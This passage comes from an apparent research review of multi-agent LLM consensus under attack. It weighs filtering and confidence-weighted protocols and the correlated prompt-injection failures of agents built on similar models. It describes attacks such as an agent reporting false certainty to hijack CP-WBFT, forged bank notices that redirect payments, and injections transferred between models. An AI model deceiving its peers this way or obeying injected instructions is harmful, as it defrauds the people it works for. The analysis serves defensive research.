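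The rule can't explain why a single attacker did so much harm, since two honest agents could still hold out. The voting instructions may be responsible. They told honest agents to continue while honest agents still disagreed, but nobody knew who was honest. An attacker that keeps proposing a different number looks like an honest agent that hasn't agreed yet, so a cautious agent has a reason to continue. Honest agents may also become less cooperative. In the game run by El Mir and colleagues, one agent always promised to cooperate and never did, which made full cooperation impossible under the rules. The share of the other agents that cooperated fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second.

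The small number of corrupted results is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. The attackers' task was to prevent agreement, and running out of time counted as a win for them, so they had little reason to push the group towards a particular wrong number. An attacker trying to do that would vote to stop as soon as enough honest agents had adopted its number. With four such attackers among twelve agents, only four of the eight honest agents would have to vote with them to end the game. Some steering would also not be counted as corruption, because a consensus on an honest agent's starting number is considered valid even if an attacker talked the group into it.

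In the accounts department, if the default is to do nothing and ask a person, a stall is better than a fraudulent payment. But a stall still helps an attacker who wants to delay a genuine payment, or to send the human reviewer so many cases that the reviewer starts approving them without looking. If the system instead acts on the latest proposal when time runs out, the attacker benefits directly from the stall.

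Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models and one attack strategy. The larger model did so much better than the smaller one that a leading model of 2026 might almost always succeed when there are no attackers. The attackers had to send every agent the same message, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is what makes the generals' problem hard. When everyone receives the same messages, honest participants can agree by applying the same fixed rule to them, however many attackers there are, although the rule might pick an attacker's number. The stalls therefore show how these agents handle disagreement, not how well a Byzantine protocol would work. The experiment also doesn't test whether injected instructions spread, because no honest agent could become an attacker by obeying a message.

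### Letting code apply the rule

In a follow-up, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) separated the agents' behaviour from the protocol. They gave 15 honest agents a similar number game and added attackers that pulled the group towards the top or bottom of the range. All the agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. The agents did not vote on when to stop. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end, regardless of who had first proposed it.

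With 15 honest agents, the classical bound allows up to seven attackers, but without help the agents failed well below that number. With six attackers, none of the ten runs reached agreement, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical algorithms. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, ordinary software sorted them and removed as many of the highest and lowest numbers as there were attackers. Agreement rose to almost 100%.

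The filter also worked when it was set for more attackers than were present. The software always removed six numbers from each end, and all ten runs succeeded in each condition, with no attackers, two or four. Without the filter, the success rates were 60%, 30% and 20%. The improvement with no attackers suggests that much of the benefit came from showing the agents a narrower range of numbers, which helped them converge.

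These attackers were easy to filter because they proposed extreme values, which the software removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range could get past it. The method also needs values with a meaningful middle. It could protect the invoice amount by discarding a proposal of $42,000 among several of $4,200. But sorting bank account numbers would not reveal which one belongs to the lift company, and a choice between paying and not paying has no middle. For answers that software can't sort, Lee and colleagues have each agent score its peers' responses and discard the lowest-scoring ones, so the filter again depends on a language model's judgement of what it reads.

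## Weighting agents by confidence when some of them lie

Classical protocols give every participant one vote because they have no measure of who is likely to be right. Language-model agents can say how sure they are, so a team could give more weight to the confident ones. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a protocol called confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). The paper reports that teams of seven agents chose the right answer even when six were malicious, although the classical bound allows for only two.

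### How CP-WBFT works

The protocol can measure confidence in two ways. One is the prompt-level probe, in which each agent reports its own confidence along with its answer, as a number from 0 to 1 on a written scale that runs from "very uncertain" to "very high confidence".

The hidden-level probe estimates the chance that an answer is right from the model's internal activations, rather than from what the agent writes about itself. It averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers and passes them to a small classifier. The researchers trained this classifier on answers they had already marked right or wrong. On maths problems, it classified about 85% of test answers correctly.

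The team then reaches its decision in two steps. First, each agent compares its confidence with that of the agents it can hear from, and if one is more confident, adopts that agent's answer. Then the system groups the agents by answer, averages the confidence within each group and returns the answer with the highest average. Group size matters only as a tie-breaker, so the answer of one agent with a confidence of 0.95 is chosen over that of six agents at 0.90.

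With the hidden-level probe, the system answered every school maths problem and safety question correctly in all seven network layouts. With the prompt-level probe, it answered 90% to 100% of the maths problems correctly but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

The perfect scores measure the system's final answer, not the individual agents' answers. In a star-shaped network with a malicious agent at the centre, only two in seven agents (29%) ended with the right answer. The system still returned the right answer because its last step compares the confidence of all seven agents. CP-WBFT therefore needs a trusted component that receives every agent's answer and confidence score.

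### Malicious agents that were only weaker

The "malicious" agents in these experiments did not attack anything. In the tests of the prompt-level probe, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini and the six malicious agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. In their published prompts, Zheng and colleagues tell agents to solve the problem and "honestly assess" their confidence, but never tell a malicious agent to mislead its peers. The attack strategies they describe only specify where the weaker agents are placed in the network.

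For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. This selection seems to have worked perfectly for the hidden-level probe. Exactly one seventh of the initial answers were right in every test, as they would be if the honest agent was always right and the other six always wrong.

For the prompt-level probe, the weaker model did much better on the maths problems, where 59% to 70% of the initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the malicious agents must have been right between 52% and 65% of the time. The safety questions came from XSTest, which is used to test whether models refuse harmless requests. All ten questions were harmless, including a request for Minnie Mouse's home address, so the worst a malicious agent could do was be too cautious.

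The experiments suggest that confidence can help a team find its most capable member when everyone is honest. They are consistent with the classical bound, because a team with more faulty agents than the bound allows can still succeed when the faults are mild, as with six weak agents doing their best. The filter for extreme numbers that Anand and Pappas tested also kept working with more attackers than the bound allows.

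An agent that lies about its confidence can defeat CP-WBFT even when the number of faulty agents is well within the bound. Suppose seven agents in the accounts department have to name the lift company's bank account. Six of them give the account in the supplier register, with confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. The seventh gives the attacker's account and reports 1.0. In the first step, all six honest agents switch to the attacker's account because a neighbour reports higher confidence. Even if they kept their answers, the second step would compare the average confidence for each account, 1.0 against about 0.90, and return the attacker's.

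The hidden-level probe is harder to cheat because an agent can't enter its own score. But it requires access to the internal activations of every agent, including the compromised one. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider it unusable against an attacker whose model the defender can't inspect. A company that runs all its agents on its own servers would have this access, even after an injection. However, the classifier learned to recognise honest mistakes, such as those an agent makes when struggling with a sum. The experiments don't show whether an agent that copies an account number from an injected email would also look uncertain.

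### One agent that claims to be certain

Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT against an agent that falsifies its confidence. Their standard team had four honest agents on a stronger model, two honest agents on a weaker one and one adversary. In each round, the adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question and reported a confidence of 1.0. The researchers ran the same test on their own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores what agents report about themselves.

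The table shows the share of agents with the right answer before and after the agents communicated, when every agent could hear every other.

| Questions | Stronger honest agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Five full commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |
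| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, a maths competition (three adversaries) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

These averages include the adversaries, which were almost always wrong, so they can be at most about 86% with one adversary and 57% with three. On the commonsense questions, the GPT-5 agents' average fell from 85% to 17% under CP-WBFT. The honest agents probably kept the right answer on five of the 30 questions, perhaps because they were also fully confident and the adversary's confidence of 1.0 gave them no reason to switch.

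The collapse on commonsense questions is the most striking result with a familiar model, but it comes from a test of 30 questions. Smaller models lost 12 points of accuracy on the five full benchmarks. Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. On HMMT-25, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had the right answer to every problem before they communicated, but under CP-WBFT they kept the right answer on only 10% of the problems.

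SAC prevented nearly all of this damage, but it did not always improve on leaving the agents alone. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 100% to 93% under SAC. A majority vote before any discussion would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents were right every time.

### Letting the receiver do the scoring

In SAC, each agent judges for itself how far to trust the answers it receives. A round has four steps:

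1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores every answer it receives from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt tells it to solve the problem independently first and then judge the proposed answer. It scores its own answer in the same way.
3. It lists the neighbours that scored below its own answer and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest. F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer has planned for.
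4. It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer higher-scoring answers but to keep its current answer if it believes that one is correct.

The protocol is "self-anchored" because each agent uses its own score as the standard for dropping others. Lee and colleagues ran six rounds. Each agent calls its model once for its first answer and twice in every round, so a team of seven makes 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answered once.

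Suppose five agents discuss which account to pay, with F set to one. Agent A has checked the register, and agent E is compromised. The scores below are invented. The last two columns show how A rates the answers when E lies clumsily and when it lies well.

| Agent | Answer | Clumsy lie | Convincing lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Account in the register | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | Account in the register | 0.85 | 0.85 |
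| C | Account in the register | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | Account in the register, badly explained | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| E | Attacker's account | 0.20 | 0.90 |

When E lies clumsily, three neighbours score below A's own 0.80. A drops E, which scores lowest, then reads B, C and D, which all support the right account, and revises its answer. E's claim to be certain would make no difference, because A never uses it.

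The filter protects an agent less when the agent has low confidence in its own answer. If A hadn't seen the register and gave its own answer a confidence of only 0.10, no neighbour would score below that, so A would drop none of them and would read E's answer along with the rest.

### Networks that survive the filter

Dropping neighbours can also split a team. Suppose two offices have three agents each, and the offices communicate only through one agent in each. If F is one, those two agents may drop each other, and the offices could then settle on different answers.

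Lee and colleagues rule this out by requiring the network to be (F+1)-robust. This means that for any two groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one group must contain an agent that hears from F+1 or more agents outside its own group. That agent can drop F of them and still hear from an outsider, so the two groups can't both ignore all outsiders. The two offices fail this test for F = 1 because no agent hears from more than one agent in the other office.

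A team of seven in which everyone hears everyone passes the test for F = 3. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most three members, so each of its members hears from at least four outsiders. Some sparser networks also pass, and they give the models less text to read. In one such network, SAC's accuracy on the 30 commonsense questions fell from 68.6% to 66.7%. CP-WBFT fell to 37.1%, a smaller loss than in the full network, possibly because the adversary reached fewer agents directly.

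If no reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, the filter also guarantees that every answer a reliable agent keeps has scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from another reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answers it keeps are true, because a false answer can earn a high score.

### Messages written to sway the scorer

In the last column of the invented example, E cites a notice from the bank, gives a plausible date for the change and explains why the register is out of date. A gives this message a score of 0.90. C and D now score below A's own answer, so A drops D, even though D was right, and puts E's answer at the top of its reading list. The guarantee still holds, because every answer A keeps scored at least 0.60, the score it gave D.

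Lee and colleagues did not test such an attack. They acknowledge that they studied only one kind of adversarial behaviour, answering a different question, which should be easy to mark down. In the maths tests, they also told honest agents to reply with only a number, so the agents exchanged little that could persuade anyone. Software could enforce this format, but a scorer can't judge an unexplained account number unless it can look it up.

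Persuasive wording can affect scores even when the scorer could check the answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding such wording to wrong maths solutions raised the marks language models gave them by up to 8%, and that larger models were not much more resistant. An 8% increase would lift E's clumsy lie from 0.20 to about 0.22, so it would only change the order of answers with similar scores. An agent that can't check the claim is more exposed to persuasive wording, because it can judge only how credible the message sounds. Agents built on the same model may also all fall for the same message.

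Ju and colleagues tested these filters against an agent trained to persuade three honest agents built on Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents answered 69% of questions correctly without the attacker and 25% with it. An adapted version of CP-WBFT raised accuracy under attack to 32%, and an adapted version of SAC raised it to 37%. A cruder filter, which didn't assess content, raised it to 46% by making each agent ignore the dissenting neighbour whose answer had the least support.

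The attacker had not trained against any of the filters, so an attacker that had might do even more harm. The adapted versions also differ from the originals. In particular, Ju and colleagues calculated each agent's confidence from its model's output probabilities, which makes CP-WBFT harder to cheat than if agents reported their own confidence. Training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attacker worked best. It brought accuracy under attack back to 69%, although the attacker had no chance to adapt to that defence either.

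### Combining the scores of several evaluators

A team could combine the scores of many agents in case one scorer is wrong. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer and separate evaluator agents judge. The workers answer without seeing each other's responses. Each evaluator then marks every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, ignores the instructions or contains bad reasoning.

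The system combines the marks by treating each evaluator's five marks as a point in five-dimensional space and finding the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' points. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. If most evaluators give an answer around 80 out of 100 and one gives it zero, the zero lowers the average much more than it lowers the median.

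One example in the paper had ten workers, eight honest evaluators and one dishonest evaluator, which gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. The answer with the highest combined score, 88.2, was correct, while the malicious worker's answer scored 28.5. Jo then added more dishonest evaluators. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but it chose the malicious answer with seven, even though there were eight honest ones.

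The geometric median made only a small difference here. Based on the published scores, a plain average would have chosen the same correct answer with up to five dishonest evaluators and the malicious answer with six. Most of the protection came from honest evaluators giving the malicious answer low marks. That answer was easy to mark down because the simulated attackers inserted advertisements into their responses and changed numbers at random. Jo notes that a malicious answer without such clear signs might score well, especially if honest evaluators disagree.

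The honest evaluators misjudged some ordinary answers. One wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6. Evaluators could make the same kind of mistake about a forged notice of new bank details, and no way of combining scores would help if most of them believed it.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a system that accepts an answer with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. Jo calculated the scores for the other two systems without running real votes, assuming that a majority would accept the answer the evaluators ranked in the middle and that a two-thirds quorum would accept one about a third of the way down. The results therefore show that a highly ranked answer is more often right than a middling one, but not how DecentLLMs compares with counting the workers' own answers.

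### Credibility earned from past answers

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, base an agent's weight on its record. Every agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. After each question, a judge model marks the team's final answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system then updates each agent's credibility:

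new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × mark)

The number η sets how fast credibility changes. If η is 0.1 and an agent contributed 60% of an answer that received −1, its credibility falls from 0.50 to 0.47. An agent that contributed nothing stays at 0.50. On later questions, a coordinator gives more weight to answers from agents with higher credibility. The agents never see these numbers, so they can't defer to a trusted liar the way agents did when Abedini and colleagues showed them trust scores.

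The main tests used five agents, three of which had orders to introduce subtle errors. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator improved most results by 5 to 20 percentage points. For example, agents built on Qwen2.5 7B went from 65% to 75.5% on school maths problems. Across all results, the changes ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

On questions about mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed at around 31% whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were adversaries. The accuracy of simpler methods fluctuated and never exceeded 24%. The benchmark's questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25%, only about six points below the stable result.

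A simple majority vote beat credibility scoring on the school maths problems, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, either to hide their role or because the honest agents had persuaded them. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may be more sophisticated and less predictable.

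A patient attacker could exploit this formula much as it could exploit trust scores. If an agent contributes the same amount each time, one bad answer lowers its credibility about as much as one good answer raises it, so an agent that lied once after months of honest work would keep almost all of its influence. The system would lower the agent's score only after the judge had marked the answer, and the payment might have gone out by then.

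The choice of judge matters more than the formula. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the Qwen agents' accuracy on the school maths problems fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged computer code poorly. On 50 programming tasks, a single agent solved 32% before any communication, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%.

A better judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that giving the judge the task and doing without the team might then be more effective. The same question arises for DecentLLMs, whose evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, while its workers ran on small open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

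## Why agents built on one model give fewer independent votes

Most of the defences described so far combine several agents' judgements, so they depend on most agents resisting an injection that fools one of them. Agents built on the same base model may all fall for the same email. Five of them can then give little more protection than one, and against some injections a majority vote does worse than a single agent.

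### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose all five agents in the accounts department open the invoice email, and the company pays only if at least three vote to pay. Each agent has a 20% chance of falling for the hidden request. That is close to the average across models in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, where attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs.

If the agents fail independently, the chance that three, four or five of them vote for the payment is

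10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

because there are ten ways to pick three agents out of five and five ways to pick four. The vote cuts the attacker's success rate from 20% to 5.8%. If the agents always fail together, all five vote the same way and the rate stays at 20%.

If any agent can make the transfer without a vote, independence helps the attacker. When each agent has a 20% chance of obeying the injected instruction, the chance that at least one of five obeys is 67% if they fail independently and 20% if they always fail together.

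### How many votes are five agents worth?

Real teams usually fall between these extremes. The failure correlation, written ρ, is 0 if two agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. To turn it into a number of votes, count an agent that falls for the injection as 1 and any other agent as 0, then take the team's average. With n independent agents, the variance of this average is v/n, where v is the variance of a single vote. Correlation raises the variance to v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by the same amount:

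n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Failure correlation (ρ) | Five agents are worth | A hundred agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 votes | 100 votes |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

However large the team, it is never worth more than 1/ρ votes. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

### Why an attacker makes matters worse

The 5.8% figure is also correct only if every injection has the same chance of success. If a fifth of injections succeed against the model 90% of the time and the rest succeed only 2.5% of the time, the average is still 20%, but the vote hardly helps.

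| Injections | Share of the total | Success against one agent | Success against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 90% | 99.1% |
| Weak | 80% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 19.8% |

These agents don't communicate, and on any one email they fail independently. But across all the emails their failures have a correlation of 0.77, so five agents are worth only 1.23 independent votes. If one agent falls for an email, the email is probably a strong one, and the others will probably fall for it too. Extra voters even make the result slightly worse, as the majority fails 19.6% of the time with three agents, 19.8% with five and almost 20% with a very large team.

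A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. With five agents voting, an injection that works on a single agent 40% of the time succeeds 32% of the time, while one that works 60% of the time succeeds 68% of the time, or 1.14 times as often.

An attacker with access to the same model can test injections beforehand and send only those that work more than half the time. If the company uses a commercial model, anyone can buy that access. A low average success rate on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a vote would stop such an attacker.

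### Sampling again and changing roles

The easiest way to get five votes is to run one model five times on the same input. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. Voting works well against mistakes that appear in only some of the runs. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models averaged 48.6% on four reasoning benchmarks with a single step-by-step solution. Taking the most common answer from several samples raised the average to 53.2%.

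Sampling the same model again doesn't change how likely it is to obey a particular injection. If the injection works 90% of the time, it will succeed in a majority of five samples 99.1% of the time. Repeated sampling would help against an injection that works only occasionally.

Developers can also give the agents different role prompts, such as accountant and auditor. These prompts change the text that comes before the email but not the model's weights. Yang and colleagues point out that agents often share training data, preferences instilled by later training and cues in their prompts, so several may repeat the same faulty reasoning. If the model treats a line in an email as the user's request because of how the line is written, as Ye and colleagues suggest, it may do so in either role.

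Giving agents different tasks could do more to make their failures independent than giving them different titles. In *BrowseSafe++*, models often followed injections that they had flagged when their only task was to look for them. An agent that only searches for injected commands may therefore fail on different emails from an agent working on the ledger, even if both use the same model. There seems to be no direct test of how much new samples or new role prompts reduce the correlation between agents' failures under injection.

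### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. They assumed that programmers who worked apart would make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, all from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent. Parts of the problem were harder than others,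 and different programmers sometimes made equivalent mistakes there.

Those programmers shared a specification and much of their education, but no code. Agents built on one model share all their weights, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently.

### Correlated mistakes on ordinary questions

Most of the measurements for language models concern ordinary mistakes, not attacks. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By the formula above, five models from one family count as 1.36 independent votes and five from different families as 1.60, so mixing families helps only a little. For all 17 models, the formula gives about 1.75, while Bugaud's more generous measure gives between 2.5 and 3.6.

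On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best single model was right but the combined vote of all 17 models was wrong. Five of the models belonged to the same family, so a mistake they shared had a large effect on the vote. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on these questions from zero to 26%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, which roughly cancelled the gain.

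Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that correlated voters have an error rate that no additional voters can remove. In their mathematical model, each question has a difficulty that affects every voter, plus an element of luck that is separate for each. If each voter errs with probability e, even the best possible way of combining infinitely many votes errs with probability

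Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying tendencies to err, which is not quite the same as the correlation between their votes.

On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated this correlation at 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. For voters that err 20% of the time, the midpoints of these ranges put the lowest possible error rate at about 17% within a family and 10% across families. In one of their examples, a team chosen for accuracy, mostly GPT models, got a question about nerve cells wrong. A mixed team got it right, although its members were less accurate on average (72% against 81%).

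Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models would fail together, using answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much smaller two answers became when compressed together rather than separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers shared more structure chose the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

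The link was modest, and so was the benefit of using it to choose teams. Five-model teams chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under a majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse teams mostly left more questions unanswered. Tieman and Markou did not study agents with tools or agents that read one another's messages, and leave both to future work.

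None of this establishes how often models obey the same injections. An agent that gets a medical question wrong usually lacks some knowledge or makes a slip in reasoning. An agent that obeys an injection in an invoice may understand the invoice and still misjudge who is allowed to give it orders. Two models could know different facts but have similar training on whose instructions to follow, or the reverse. Attackers also search for inputs that make models fail, whereas exam questions aren't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

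### The Gray Swan competition

The largest source of evidence on whether agents obey the same injected instructions is a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

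The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. Models that couldn't process images received 2,449. Each attack ran once per model, including the model it had originally fooled.

Many attacks that had worked once failed when repeated, even on the same model. But on Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, about the same share as on several of the weakest models. An attack that had worked once on Opus 4.5 was therefore about a hundred times as likely to work as the average attempt. This means some injections are far stronger than others, as in the example with strong and weak emails.

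These figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated the failures of two agents built on Opus 4.5 are. If p is the overall attack success rate and r is the success rate when a successful attack is rerun, the correlation is (r − p)/(1 − p). With p at 0.5% and r at 50% or more, it is at least 0.5, so five such agents would count as no more than 1.67 independent votes. The estimate is rough because the reruns used a selection of the successful attacks, and for Opus 4.5 there were only 44.

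### Attacks that carry over to other models

Whether an attack worked on other models, which researchers call transfer, depended heavily on which model it had first beaten.

| Model the attack first beat | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

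Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models use simpler tricks. Another possible explanation is that injections differ in strength and models differ in resistance, so an injection strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 will usually beat the others too, whatever weakness it exploits.

Two groups of nearly identical attacks each worked on nine models. One presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, and its 63 versions succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The other began with harmless content, such as a job application, and had 19 versions across three scenarios. The wording varied slightly within each group, so a single text may not have beaten all nine models. One participant wrote all 63 simulation attacks, which shows that one person's discovery can compromise models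 from different companies.

Transfer probably looks more common here than it would be for an ordinary injection, because the researchers reran only attacks that had already succeeded at least once. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and then try it on others, so an attack listed under Opus 4.5 may have worked on several other models first. In the main rounds, Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If those were the easiest to attack, many different attacks would have worked on other models in them too.

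Attackers in the competition also had other advantages. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to switch off additional filters. The transfer rates therefore describe what a well-informed attacker can achieve against the models themselves, not how often a hidden instruction in a real invoice would fool two different agents.

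Attacks developed on weak models can also work on strong ones. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that grade text, cites work by Raina and colleagues in which short phrases found with small models also raised the scores that much larger models gave. Attacks still transfer between models from 2026. Yin, Jin and colleagues report in *Climbing the Hill* (2026) that an attacker trained to beat GPT-5.6 Terra also beat six other models in 21.8% to 95.4% of test cases within ten attempts.

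### Two models facing the same 630 injections

Testing every model on the same attacks avoids most of the competition's selection problems. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 18 tasks on copies of popular websites with 35 injections, making 630 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Of the six models tested, GPT-5 was the most resistant, with attacks succeeding in 13% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 was the least resistant, at 43%.

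Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other five models 74% to 90% of the time, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 26% to 54% of the time. In total, 80 injections worked on GPT-5, so about 59 to 72 of them also worked on each of the other models.

| Second model | Fooled the second model | Fooled both it and GPT-5 | Expected if failures were independent | Failure correlation with GPT-5 |
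|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 22 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 | 0.35 |

GPT-5's failures overlapped more with those of Claude, a rival company's model, than with those of GPT-OSS-120B, which is also an OpenAI model. A high transfer rate is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses when a model falls for many injections in general. In the table, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 fell for almost the same number of GPT-5's 80 injections, but DeepSeek-R1 fell for so many injections overall that much of its overlap with GPT-5 would have happened by chance.

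If a company let its agent click only when GPT-5 and Claude both chose to, 72 of the 630 injections would succeed, compared with 80 for GPT-5 alone. Replacing Claude with Llama 4 Maverick would reduce this to 59, but Llama completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it would also block most legitimate work. Adding GPT-5 to an agent that relied on DeepSeek-R1 would help much more, reducing failures from 273 to 71, but nearly all of that improvement would come from GPT-5's own resistance, since GPT-5 alone failed 80 times.

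Some of the overlap in failures comes from the design of the attacks. Planted buttons worked much better than links and accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 113 of Claude's 128. If half of the cases used buttons, this difference alone would raise the expected number of shared failures from 16 to about 28. The actual number was 72, so the two models must have shared other weaknesses too.

### How many attacks does it take to break a group of models?

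Transfer rates describe pairs of models. To measure weakness shared across a whole group, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed counting how many different attacks someone would need to defeat every model in it. For a group of eight models, the count ranges from one, if a single attack breaks them all, to eight, if each model needs its own attack. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of genetically similar plants.

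Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. To test its effect, the researchers trained two groups of models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks their search needed to break every model in a group.

| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Opus 4.6 outputs |
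|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

After both stages, breaking the group of six took fewer than two attacks on average. Part of the drop may have come from the models becoming easier to break individually, because the search counted one attack per model whenever it failed to break the whole group. In a third group, of ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%.

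Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model answer a harmful request, and the attacker had full access to the models' weights. They did not test injections hidden in documents. If distillation has a similar effect on injections, a team of models with different names could share weaknesses inherited from one teacher model, and a buyer would often have no way to find out.

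### One model or several

The most direct evidence on how injections affect votes comes from models that grade text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models from one family reduced attack success much less than mixed committees did, and attributes the difference to correlated errors. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, and scoring text is simpler than deciding what to do with an email. An experiment could measure the correlation properly by giving the same injections to five agents on one model and to five on different models, and recording each agent's decision before any discussion.

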